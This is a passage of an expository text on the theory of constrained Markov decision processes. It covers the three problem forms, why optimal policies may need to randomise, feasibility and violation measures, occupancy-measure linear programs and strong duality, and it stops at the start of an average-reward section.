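# Theoretical guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes

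## Constrained Markov decision processes and the kinds of guarantee

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the process is in one of $S$ states, an agent picks one of $A$ actions, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$ at each step and tries to maximise its expected total. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget $b$.

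The model comes from operations research. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) traces it to 1960, when several authors independently showed how to solve ordinary MDPs by linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Extra constraints fit naturally into such a program, and Kallenberg takes chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes as the starting point for their study. His example is inventory management, where a firm wants the lowest total cost subject to a limit on shortages. Derman and Veinott's two-page paper *Constrained Markov decision chains* followed in *Management Science* in 1972. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.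 Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn the process from experience, later adopted the model to express safety requirements.

### The problem in three forms

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives a probability to each action, depending on the state and possibly on the step or the whole history. The value of a policy is the total it collects on average. In the finite-horizon form, an episode starts in a fixed state, lasts $H$ steps and then ends, so the reward value and the cost value are

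$$V_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_c^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and the CMDP is the problem

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b .$$

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, state it in this form, with per-step rewards and costs between 0 and 1. A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. We write $\pi^*$ for the best feasible policy and $V_r^*$ for its reward value. With several costs, each cost $c_i$ has its own constraint $V_{c_i}^\pi\le b_i$.

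The discounted form has no last step. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $0\le\gamma<1$, and the value becomes $V_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$, with the same change for cost. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which plays the part that $H$ plays in an episode. In the average-reward form the process also runs for ever, but all steps count equally, and the values are long-run averages per step:

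$$V_r^\pi=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and likewise for cost. The lower limit is there because the running average need not settle down under every policy.

Papers differ in the direction of the constraint inequality. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) treat $c$ as a second reward that must reach a threshold, so their constraint is $V_c\ge b$. Replacing $c$ by $1-c$ and $b$ by $1/(1-\gamma)-b$ turns their problem into the one above.

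How complicated an optimal policy must be depends on the form of the CMDP. Kallenberg notes that discounted CMDPs always have an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The same holds for average reward if the process is unichain, meaning that under any fixed deterministic rule it ends up in one recurring group of states. If there can be several such groups, the optimal policy may have to change its rule over time. In finite-horizon problems, the policy's action probabilities may need to depend on the step as well as the state, but not on the rest of the history. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which uses the model to assign patients to treatments, derives this finite-horizon result for its setting from Altman's theorems.

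### An example in which the best policy must randomise

Take an episode with a single step and two actions. "Fast" earns reward 1 and costs 1. "Slow" earns 0.4 and costs nothing. The budget is 0.25. If a policy plays fast with probability $p$, then

$$V_r=p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.6p,\qquad V_c=p .$$

Reward rises with $p$, and the budget caps $p$ at 0.25, so the best policy plays fast a quarter of the time and earns 0.55. The only deterministic policy within the budget always plays slow and earns 0.4.

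This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. The need to randomise is also why a fixed penalty on cost cannot replace the constraint. Suppose we subtract $\lambda$ from the reward per unit of cost, so that fast is worth $1-\lambda$ and slow 0.4. The agent always plays fast if $\lambda<0.6$ and always plays slow if $\lambda>0.6$. At $\lambda=0.6$ it is indifferent between all policies, including the one that always plays fast and exceeds the cost budget fourfold. No value of $\lambda$ makes the policy that plays fast a quarter of the time the only optimal one. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that, with the right penalty, the constrained optimum is also optimal for the penalised problem, but usually so are infinitely many other policies.

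The post's own example shows a further departure from ordinary MDPs, in that the best policy in one state can depend on how often the process starts in another. There are two states, left and right. An agent on the right collects 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of credit. An agent on the left can stay, which earns no reward and uses no credit, or move right, which earns 1 unit of reward and uses 1 unit of credit. Expected credit must not be negative, and only the first step counts. If the process starts on the left with probability $\beta>1/2$, the best policy stays there with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is two thirds for $\beta=0.75$ and 1 for $\beta=1$. The probability depends on $\beta$ because credit collected in runs that start on the right offsets credit used in runs that start on the left.

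Ordinary MDPs obey Bellman's principle of optimality, which means that from any state onwards, an optimal policy does what would be optimal if the process had begun there. Backward induction, which works backwards from the last step, relies on this principle. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that constraints can break the principle, in which case backward induction can't be used.

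A company that randomises what each customer sees, or how a car drives, will have trouble explaining individual decisions, and the blog post accepts this as a serious reason to want deterministic policies. However, allowing only deterministic policies in the fast/slow example loses 0.15, more than a quarter of the attainable reward. The post also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of budgets is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

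### Room under the budget

Many results depend on how much slack the constraint leaves. The Slater margin, which takes its name from a condition in convex optimisation, is

$$\zeta=\max_\pi\,\big(b-V_c^\pi\big),$$

the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the budget. With several budgets it is the largest amount by which one policy can stay under all of them at once. In the example the safest policy plays slow always, so $\zeta=0.25$.

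To allow for errors in its estimates, an algorithm may aim for a budget of $b-\Delta$ instead of $b$. A mixture that gives weight $\Delta/\zeta$ to the safest policy and the rest to the best policy $\pi^*$ meets this tighter budget and gives up at most a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the reward at stake. The loss is small when the margin $\zeta$ is much larger than $\Delta$, but it can grow to most of the reward as $\zeta$ shrinks. If $\Delta$ exceeds $\zeta$, no policy meets the tighter budget.

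The margin $\zeta$ is a property of the problem, and the agent need not know which policy attains it. Some algorithms also need to start from a baseline policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe, with a known margin $d$ such that $V_c^{\pi_0}\le b-d$. An operator who already runs a cautious policy that plays fast 15% of the time has $d=0.10$. By definition $d\le\zeta$, and $d$ may be much smaller. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives an algorithm that starts from a baseline with margin $d$ and first searches, without exceeding the budget, for a policy whose margin is at least half of $\zeta$.

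### Optimising, returning a policy, and learning on the job

Theorems about CMDPs fall into three groups, which differ in what the agent knows and in what they count.

Convergence results assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all known, so they involve no data, and they bound the number of iterations that an optimiser needs. A typical result is that after $T$ iterations the optimiser's output falls short of $V_r^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. This output may be the last iterate, which is the final policy alone, or the average iterate, which is a mixture policy that draws one of the policies produced at random at the start and follows it throughout. A guarantee for the average iterate is weaker than one for the last iterate. In the example, a method that adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ and lets the agent respond with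 a best deterministic policy will switch between always fast and always slow as $\lambda$ hovers around 0.6. Neither policy is good by itself, but the mixture is close to optimal if about a quarter of the policies produced are "always fast".

Sample complexity results bound how many samples an algorithm needs to return a good policy when the model is unknown. In the simplest setting, the samples come from a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state $s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for any state and action the algorithm requests. Drawing $N$ samples for every pair takes $SAN$ samples in total. Without a simulator, the agent has to play episodes and can sample only from states it reaches.

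The returned policy $\hat\pi$ has to meet one of two standards, each with high probability. Relaxed feasibility tolerates a small overspend:

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b+\varepsilon .$$

Strict feasibility keeps the same tolerance for reward and allows none for cost:

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ in the example, relaxed feasibility accepts any $p$ from about 0.17 to 0.30, and strict feasibility accepts any $p$ from about 0.17 to 0.25. Estimating the model and solving the estimated problem targets the upper end of the strict range. If fast has a random cost with mean 1 and the estimated mean is 0.9, this procedure returns $p=0.25/0.9\approx0.28$, which satisfies relaxed feasibility but not strict feasibility. Liu and colleagues address this by solving the estimated problem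 with a shifted budget, which is $b-\Delta$ for strict feasibility and slightly above $b$ for relaxed feasibility. Lowering the budget makes the bounds depend on $\zeta$. Both standards apply only to the final policy, so an algorithm may satisfy strict feasibility even if it exceeded the budget in every episode it played to gather data, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a road.

Regret results judge the learning itself. The agent plays $K$ episodes, choosing a policy $\pi_k$ for each, and its regret is the total reward it lost against the best feasible policy:

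$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

In an ordinary MDP no term of this sum can be negative. In a CMDP an agent that ignores the budget can beat $V_r^*$, so a regret bound means little without a bound on violation next to it. There are two ways to add violations up:

$$\text{net: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big),\qquad \text{positive: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\,V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big\}.$$

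In the net sum, episodes that satisfy the constraint with slack offset episodes that violate it, which Efroni and colleagues describe as a cancellation of errors. The positive sum, also called strong or hard violation, does not allow this offsetting. A bound on the positive sum implies the same bound on the net sum, but not the reverse. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to reward and bounds a strong regret that sums only the positive parts of $V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_k}$. Four ways of playing the fast/slow example for $K$ episodes show how much the measures can differ.

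| Policy in each episode | Regret | Strong regret | Net violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast in every fourth episode, slow in the rest | 0 | 0.1125K | 0 | 0.1875K |
| Always fast | −0.45K | 0 | 0.75K | 0.75K |
| Always slow | 0.15K | 0.15K | −0.25K | 0 |

The second row has perfect regret and perfect net violation, although one episode in four runs at four times the budget. An observer who saw only how often each action came up could hardly distinguish it from the first row, where fast also comes up about a quarter of the time. Positive violation measures the policies the agent chose to run. The difference between the rows probably doesn't matter for a monthly power budget, but it does for a medical trial in which each episode is a patient, because assigning every fourth patient to the costly treatment is different from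 giving every patient an equal chance of receiving it.

The strictest requirement on a learner is zero violation in every episode, meaning that with high probability $V_c^{\pi_k}\le b$ for all $k \ge 1$. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee this, because its first policy might already violate the constraint. The baseline policy and its margin $d$ provide the knowledge it needs.

Average-reward problems have no episodes, so *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) measures regret and constraint violation over the $T$ steps of a single uninterrupted run.

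Guarantees for learning also yield guarantees for a returned policy. If the agent returns the uniform mixture of its $K$ policies, the mixture's reward shortfall is $\mathrm{Reg}(K)/K$ and its constraint violation is the net violation divided by $K$. When $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ and the net violation are both at most $\varepsilon K$, the mixture meets the relaxed standard. Bounding net violation is enough because the mixture's expected cost is the average of its components' expected costs. The converse fails, since the returned policy can be good even if the episodes that led to it had large regret or violation.

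### What an expected-cost budget permits

All of these guarantees concern expected cost, which can stay within a budget even when individual runs exceed it. The optimal policy in the example meets its budget of $b = 0.25$ exactly, but it costs 1 in a quarter of its runs and 0 in the rest. When costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that a run costs at least $x$ with probability at most $b/x$. The example attains this bound at $x=1$, so the constraint alone cannot guarantee a lower probability.

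A safety theorem that holds "with high probability" may still bound only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that every policy the agent selects has an expected cost within the budget. A single trajectory may still exceed the budget, which is too weak a guarantee for some uses. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of driving, where even one collision is unacceptable, and argues for limiting the probability of an unsafe event directly. The most demanding version, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among its alternatives, requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. In the example, this requirement rules out fast altogether and cuts the best reward from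 0.55 to 0.4.

With a suitable cost function, a constraint on expected cost can also bound the probability that a run is ever unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run over times $0$ to $T$ that should avoid unsafe states with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose each unsafe step has cost $1-\delta/(T+1)$, each safe step has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the budget is zero. The total cost of a run is then its number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so the constraint keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The probability of any unsafe step is therefore also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the guarantee loosens by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The constraint also excludes some policies that meet the probability requirement. For example, a policy that enters unsafe states in one run out of a thousand,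 but then stays there for 500 steps, has an expected count of 0.5. It violates the cost constraint for $\delta=0.01$, even though its probability of ever being unsafe is ten times smaller than the limit.

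## Occupancy measures, linear programming and strong duality

A policy's value need not be concave in its action probabilities, because what the agent does in one state affects which states it reaches later. Suppose an agent faces two gates in a row, can go through or stop at each, and earns 1 for passing both. If it goes through the first gate with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, its value is $p_1p_2$. Always going through has value 1 and always stopping has value 0, but the policy halfway between them, which goes through each gate with probability 1/2, has value 1/4, while concavity would require at least 1/2. The standard theory of convex optimisation therefore doesn't cover a CMDP written in terms of policies, but it does cover the same CMDP once we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state.

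### The constrained problem as a linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Many papers multiply it by $1-\gamma$, which makes it a probability distribution. Each visit to $(s,a)$ earns $r(s,a)$ and costs $c(s,a)$, so

$$V_r^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad V_c^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

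Both values are linear in $\mu$. The measure itself cannot be arbitrary, since the agent can only act in a state if it started there or arrived there. Writing $\beta(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, this gives one flow equation per state:

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Conversely, every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$, with arbitrary actions in states where the denominator is zero. For this policy the flow equations become a linear system in the state totals $\sum_a\mu(s,a)$, which has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same argument to show why stationary policies are enough. The occupancy measure of any policy, even a history-dependent one, satisfies the flow equations, so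 the stationary policy that the formula extracts from it has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same reward and cost.

The CMDP is now a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b\ \text{ and the flow equations.}$$

The linear program has $SA$ unknowns, $S$ equations and one inequality per budget, and can be solved in polynomial time with standard solvers. In the finite-horizon form, each step $h$ has its own measure $\mu_h$, and the flow equations set the probability of being in each state at step $h+1$ equal to the total probability of moving there from step $h$.

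Averaging two occupancy measures is different from averaging two sets of action probabilities. In the gate example, the average of the measures for "always go" and "always stop" is the occupancy measure of a policy that goes through the first gate half the time and through the second gate always, because only runs of "always go" reach the second gate. This policy has value 1/2 and behaves like a mixture policy that picks one of the two original policies at random at the start.

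### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

A linear program of this kind attains its maximum at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are equations and budgets. With $m$ budgets and all $S$ states reached, an optimal corner therefore has at most $S+m$ positive entries. Each state needs at least one, which leaves at most $m$ for extra actions, so some optimal policy randomises in at most $m$ states. Unreached states don't change this bound of $m$, since their equations drop out along with their entries. The fast/slow example has one state and one budget, so a corner has at most two positive entries, and the optimal policy uses both actions.

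*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for countably many states and compact sets of actions. A stationary policy that randomises in one state may have to do so infinitely often, each time it returns to that state. The paper therefore also constructs an optimal policy that randomises only up to some fixed step and then follows a deterministic stationary rule. This policy also uses at most $m$ extra actions through randomising.

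The corner argument also bounds the number of policies a mixture needs. A corner of the region cut out by $m$ budgets lies on a face of the occupancy polytope of dimension at most $m$, so it is an average of at most $m+1$ corners of the polytope, each of which is a deterministic policy. With one budget, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough, such as "always fast" with weight 1/4 and "always slow" with weight 3/4.

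### The Lagrangian and its dual

A linear program needs a known model and a manageable number of states. The alternative is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi+\lambda\,(b-V_c^\pi),\qquad\lambda\ge 0,$$

and for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ it is the value of an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, plus the constant $\lambda b$. Any method for ordinary MDPs can maximise it. The maximum, $d(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, is the dual function.

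If $\pi$ is feasible, then $b-V_c^\pi\ge 0$, so $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge V_r^\pi$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. Therefore $d(\lambda)\ge V_r^*$, and every multiplier gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the smallest such bound, $D^*=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}d(\lambda)$. It has one variable per constraint, regardless of the number of states, and is convex because $d$ is a maximum of affine functions of $\lambda$. The duality gap is $D^*-V_r^*$, and strong duality means that it is zero.

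In the fast/slow example,

$$d(\lambda)=\max(1-\lambda,\;0.4)+0.25\lambda .$$

The dual function falls from 1 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.55 at $\lambda=0.6$ and then rises, so $D^*=0.55$, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy.

### Why the gap is zero

For a problem that is not concave in the policy, there is no general reason to expect this. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved it for discounted CMDPs with compact, possibly continuous sets of states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under every budget ($\zeta>0$). Their proof studies the best reward as a function of the budget,

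$$P(\xi)=\max_\pi\{V_r^\pi:\ V_c^\pi\le b-\xi\},$$

which they call the perturbation function. A positive $\xi$ tightens the budget, and $P(0)=V_r^*$.

The main step is to show that $P$ is concave. Take two budget changes $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the best policies for them. (If no policy meets one of the two budgets, $P$ is $-\infty$ there and there is nothing to prove.) For a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, we need a policy that earns $\alpha P(\xi_1)+(1-\alpha)P(\xi_2)$ and costs at most $b-\alpha\xi_1-(1-\alpha)\xi_2$. We get one by averaging the occupancy measures of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, since averaging their action probabilities can fail, as in the gates example. Vivek Borkar proved in 1988 that the set of occupancy measures is convex, so $\alpha\mu^{\pi_1}+(1-\alpha)\mu^{\pi_2}$ is the occupancy measure of some policy $\pi_\alpha$. Because the rewards are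 bounded, every value is the integral of the reward against the occupancy measure (a sum in the finite case). By linearity, $\pi_\alpha$ earns exactly the averaged reward, and its cost is within the averaged budget. The best reward under that budget is at least what $\pi_\alpha$ earns, so $P$ is concave.

Paternain and colleagues then cite a standard result of convex analysis, the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, by which concavity of $P$ and Slater's condition together imply strong duality. For one budget it is easy to see why. Slater's condition makes $P$ finite on both sides of $\xi=0$, and at such a point a concave function has a straight line that touches its graph and never goes below it. Since $P$ cannot increase as the budget tightens, the slope of the line is $-\lambda^*$ for some $\lambda^*\ge 0$, and

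$$P(\xi)\le V_r^*-\lambda^*\xi\quad\text{for all }\xi .$$

Let $\pi$ be any policy, feasible or not, and set $\xi=b-V_c^\pi$. The policy meets the budget $b-\xi$ exactly, so $V_r^\pi\le P(\xi)\le V_r^*-\lambda^*(b-V_c^\pi)$. Rearranging gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\le V_r^*$. This holds for every policy, so $d(\lambda^*)\le V_r^*$. Weak duality gives $d(\lambda^*)\ge V_r^*$, so the two are equal.

The proof also shows that $\lambda^*$ is the extra reward per unit of additional budget, for small increases in the budget. In the example, a larger budget lets the agent play fast more often, and each unit of cost adds 0.6 to the reward from playing slow.

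Similar results hold beyond the discounted case. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* found no gap between the primal and dual linear programs for total costs, under suitable conditions. The argument requires linearity in the occupancy measure. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies constraints on the largest cost along a trajectory instead of the sum, and proves that a gap can remain even when Slater's condition holds. An uncertain transition model can also create a gap.

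### What Slater's condition is for

Strong duality for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions doesn't require Slater's condition, though papers routinely assume it for that purpose. A linear program with a feasible point and a bounded objective always has the same optimal value as its dual, and the dual attains its minimum. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves strong duality this way, from linear programming alone, and bounds the multiplier separately.

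In infinite problems, an optimal multiplier may not exist. Suppose that in a single step the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, earns reward $a$ and consumes $a^2$, with a budget of 0. The only feasible choice is $a=0$, so $V_r^*=0$ and $\zeta=0$. The dual function is $\max_a(a-\lambda a^2)=1/(4\lambda)$ for $\lambda\ge 1/2$, which tends to 0 as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite multiplier attains 0. The graph of $P$ is vertical at the edge of the feasible budgets, so it has no supporting line of finite slope there.

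Slater's condition also limits the size of $\lambda^*$, and this use matters in finite problems too. Let $\bar\pi$ be the safest policy, with $b-V_c^{\bar\pi}=\zeta>0$. By strong duality,

$$V_r^*=d(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)=V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\zeta,$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta}\le\frac{H}{\zeta}$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the discounted form $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, and with several budgets the same bound holds for the sum of the multipliers. In the fast/slow example the safest policy earns 0.4, so the first bound is $(0.55-0.4)/0.25=0.6$, which is exactly $\lambda^*$. It is tight because reward rises along a straight line from the safest policy to the best feasible one. If the line bends, the slope at the budget is smaller than the average slope from the safest policy, and the bound overshoots. In the example with cost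 $a^2$ and a small budget $b$, the agent earns $\sqrt b$ and the margin is $b$, so the bound is $1/\sqrt b$ and the true multiplier is half that.

The cruder bound $H/\zeta$ is 4 in the fast/slow example, nearly seven times too large. Algorithms still use it because computing it doesn't require knowing any policy's reward. Most primal-dual methods search for $\lambda$ in an interval such as $[0,H/\zeta]$, so their guarantees get worse as $\zeta$ shrinks. An operator who doesn't know $\zeta$ but has a baseline policy with margin $d$ can repeat the derivation with the baseline in place of $\bar\pi$ to get the bound $H/d$, which is 10 for the baseline that plays fast 15% of the time.

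If no policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, a finite problem still has an optimal multiplier, but the horizon does not bound its size. For example, if the fast action earned 1 at a cost of 0.001, the slow action earned 0.4 at no cost, and the budget were zero, every multiplier of at least 600 would be optimal.

### The right price does not yield the right policy

Minimising $d$ to find $\lambda^*$ and then solving the ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda^*c$ can fail to solve the constrained MDP, because strong duality equates the primal and dual optimal values but not the two MDPs' sets of optimal policies.

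Every optimal policy of the CMDP maximises $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$, but the converse is false. If $\pi$ is a maximiser, then $L(\pi,\lambda^*)=V_r^*$, which rearranges to

$$V_r^\pi=V_r^*+\lambda^*(V_c^\pi-b).$$

A maximiser may exceed the budget, in which case it earns $V_r^*$ plus $\lambda^*$ times the overspend, or it may use less than the budget and earn correspondingly less. It solves the CMDP only if it is feasible and, where $\lambda^*>0$, uses the whole budget. In the fast/slow example, where every policy is a maximiser at $\lambda^*=0.6$, "always fast" exceeds the budget by 0.75 and earns $0.55+0.6\times0.75=1$.

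This holds beyond the example. Maximising the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ is an ordinary MDP problem, so some deterministic policy attains the maximum. When every optimal policy of the CMDP is randomised, that deterministic policy is not optimal for the CMDP, yet an MDP solver may well return it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy earns the same on average, but only the uniform one is safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, an optimal policy of a CMDP is a best response to $\lambda^*$, and $\lambda^*$ in turn minimises the Lagrangian at that policy.

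*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and has a base $R_0$ between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two allowed actions with probability 1/2 everywhere solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Suppose instead that the requirements are replaced by fixed rewards per step of 1 at the base, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which is the maximum possible. If the larger weight exceeds 1, it stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, all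 policies earn the same average reward. No choice of weights singles out the policies that meet the requirements, even though the duality gap is zero.

Their remedy keeps updating the multipliers while the agent operates. Training produces a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that takes the multipliers as part of its state and maximises the Lagrangian for each value of them, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. During operation the agent follows $\pi(\cdot,\lambda)$ for a short stretch, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost exceeded the budget or lowers it (never below zero) if the cost was under budget, so $\lambda$ tracks the accumulated deficit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if some policy is strictly feasible and each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of long-run cost, the running averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The expected average reward falls short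 of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier updates and $B$ bounds the difference between a step's cost and the budget. In a simulation with four regions to watch for 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

However, none of the individual policies along the way is guaranteed to be good. In the three-state example, the robot switches between never staying in $R_1$ and always staying there, and only the average over many stretches is one third. Returning a mixture of all the policies visited is safe in expectation, but with neural networks this requires storing every one of them. When the model is known and small enough, solving the linear program avoids this problem, because the solution is an occupancy measure that gives the policy directly.

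### Deterministic policies

The results so far allow randomised policies. Restricting a finite CMDP to deterministic policies doesn't change the dual function, because for every $\lambda$ some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, but it can lower the constrained optimum. In the fast/slow example, the dual bound remains 0.55 while the best deterministic policy within the budget earns 0.4, a gap of 0.15. In general, the gap for deterministic policies equals the reward that randomisation adds.

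Finding the best deterministic policy is also computationally hard. *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) shows that the problem contains the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a directed graph has a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the reduction. Treat vertices as states and outgoing edges as actions, and reward each departure from a chosen vertex $s_0$ with 1. A deterministic policy that returns to $s_0$ every $n$ steps collects

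$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

so its value determines $n$. It cannot visit any other vertex twice in between, since it would then repeat that loop for ever and never return. Hence, in a graph with $N$ vertices, a deterministic policy has value $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ exactly when it traces a Hamiltonian cycle. Two constraints, one limiting the value from above and one from below, turn this into a question of feasibility. A randomised policy can reach the same value by mixing shorter and longer loops, which is why the linear program doesn't solve the graph problem by the back door. The 2000 paper also proves hardness for stationary policies, randomised ones included, when the objective combines several discount factors. Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and a single linear program no longer describes them all.

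Strong duality can hold for deterministic policies when the state space is continuous. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes that neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to a single state, which is reasonable for physical systems with continuous noise. Under this assumption, deterministic policies attain the same combinations of reward and cost as the full set of policies, and the set of these combinations is convex. If a strictly feasible policy also exists, the duality gap is zero. Intuitively, randomness in the state can replace randomness in the action. If each fast/slow episode began with a reading drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the rule "fast if the reading is below 0.25" would be deterministic and optimal. This rule would hardly be easier to justify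 to someone affected by the decision than a randomized policy, because the reading has nothing to do with the merits of either action.

### Policies with limited parameters

Practical algorithms search over a family of policies, such as the settings of a neural network, which need not be convex in any useful sense. Paternain and colleagues bound the effect of this restriction. They assume that for any policy, the family contains one whose distribution over actions differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in total absolute difference in every state. Errors accumulate over time, and they show that the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one, differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

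The rest of the argument resembles the earlier one about tightening a budget. Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and measure all values per step, that is, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Tighten the budget by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, take the best policy for the tighter budget, and replace it with its closest imitation in the family. The imitation meets the original budget, and the total loss is at most

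$$\big(1+\lambda^*_\varepsilon\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda^*_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for the tighter budget. The dual value for the family also lies within this distance below the true optimum. Paternain and colleagues state the bound for discounted totals, but their estimate of the occupancy error supports it only for per-step values, and totals pick up another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

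The bound depends on the Slater margin through the multiplier. Let $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, so that $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)=0.01$. If the safest policy stays 0.1 per step under the budget, $\lambda^*_\varepsilon$ is at most $1/(0.1-0.01)\approx 11$, and the loss is at most 0.12 per step. If the margin is 0.02, the multiplier can reach 100 and the bound exceeds the whole reward range of 1, so it is uninformative. The assumption on the family is also stronger than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, the networks in common use usually output only the mean of an action distribution, sometimes with its variance, and so cannot imitate every policy however large they are. In the paper's gridworld experiment, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge, the gap grew as the state representation became coarser, and with the coarsest one the agent did not learn a successful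 policy.

### Average reward

With long-run averages the flow equations lose their starting term and become

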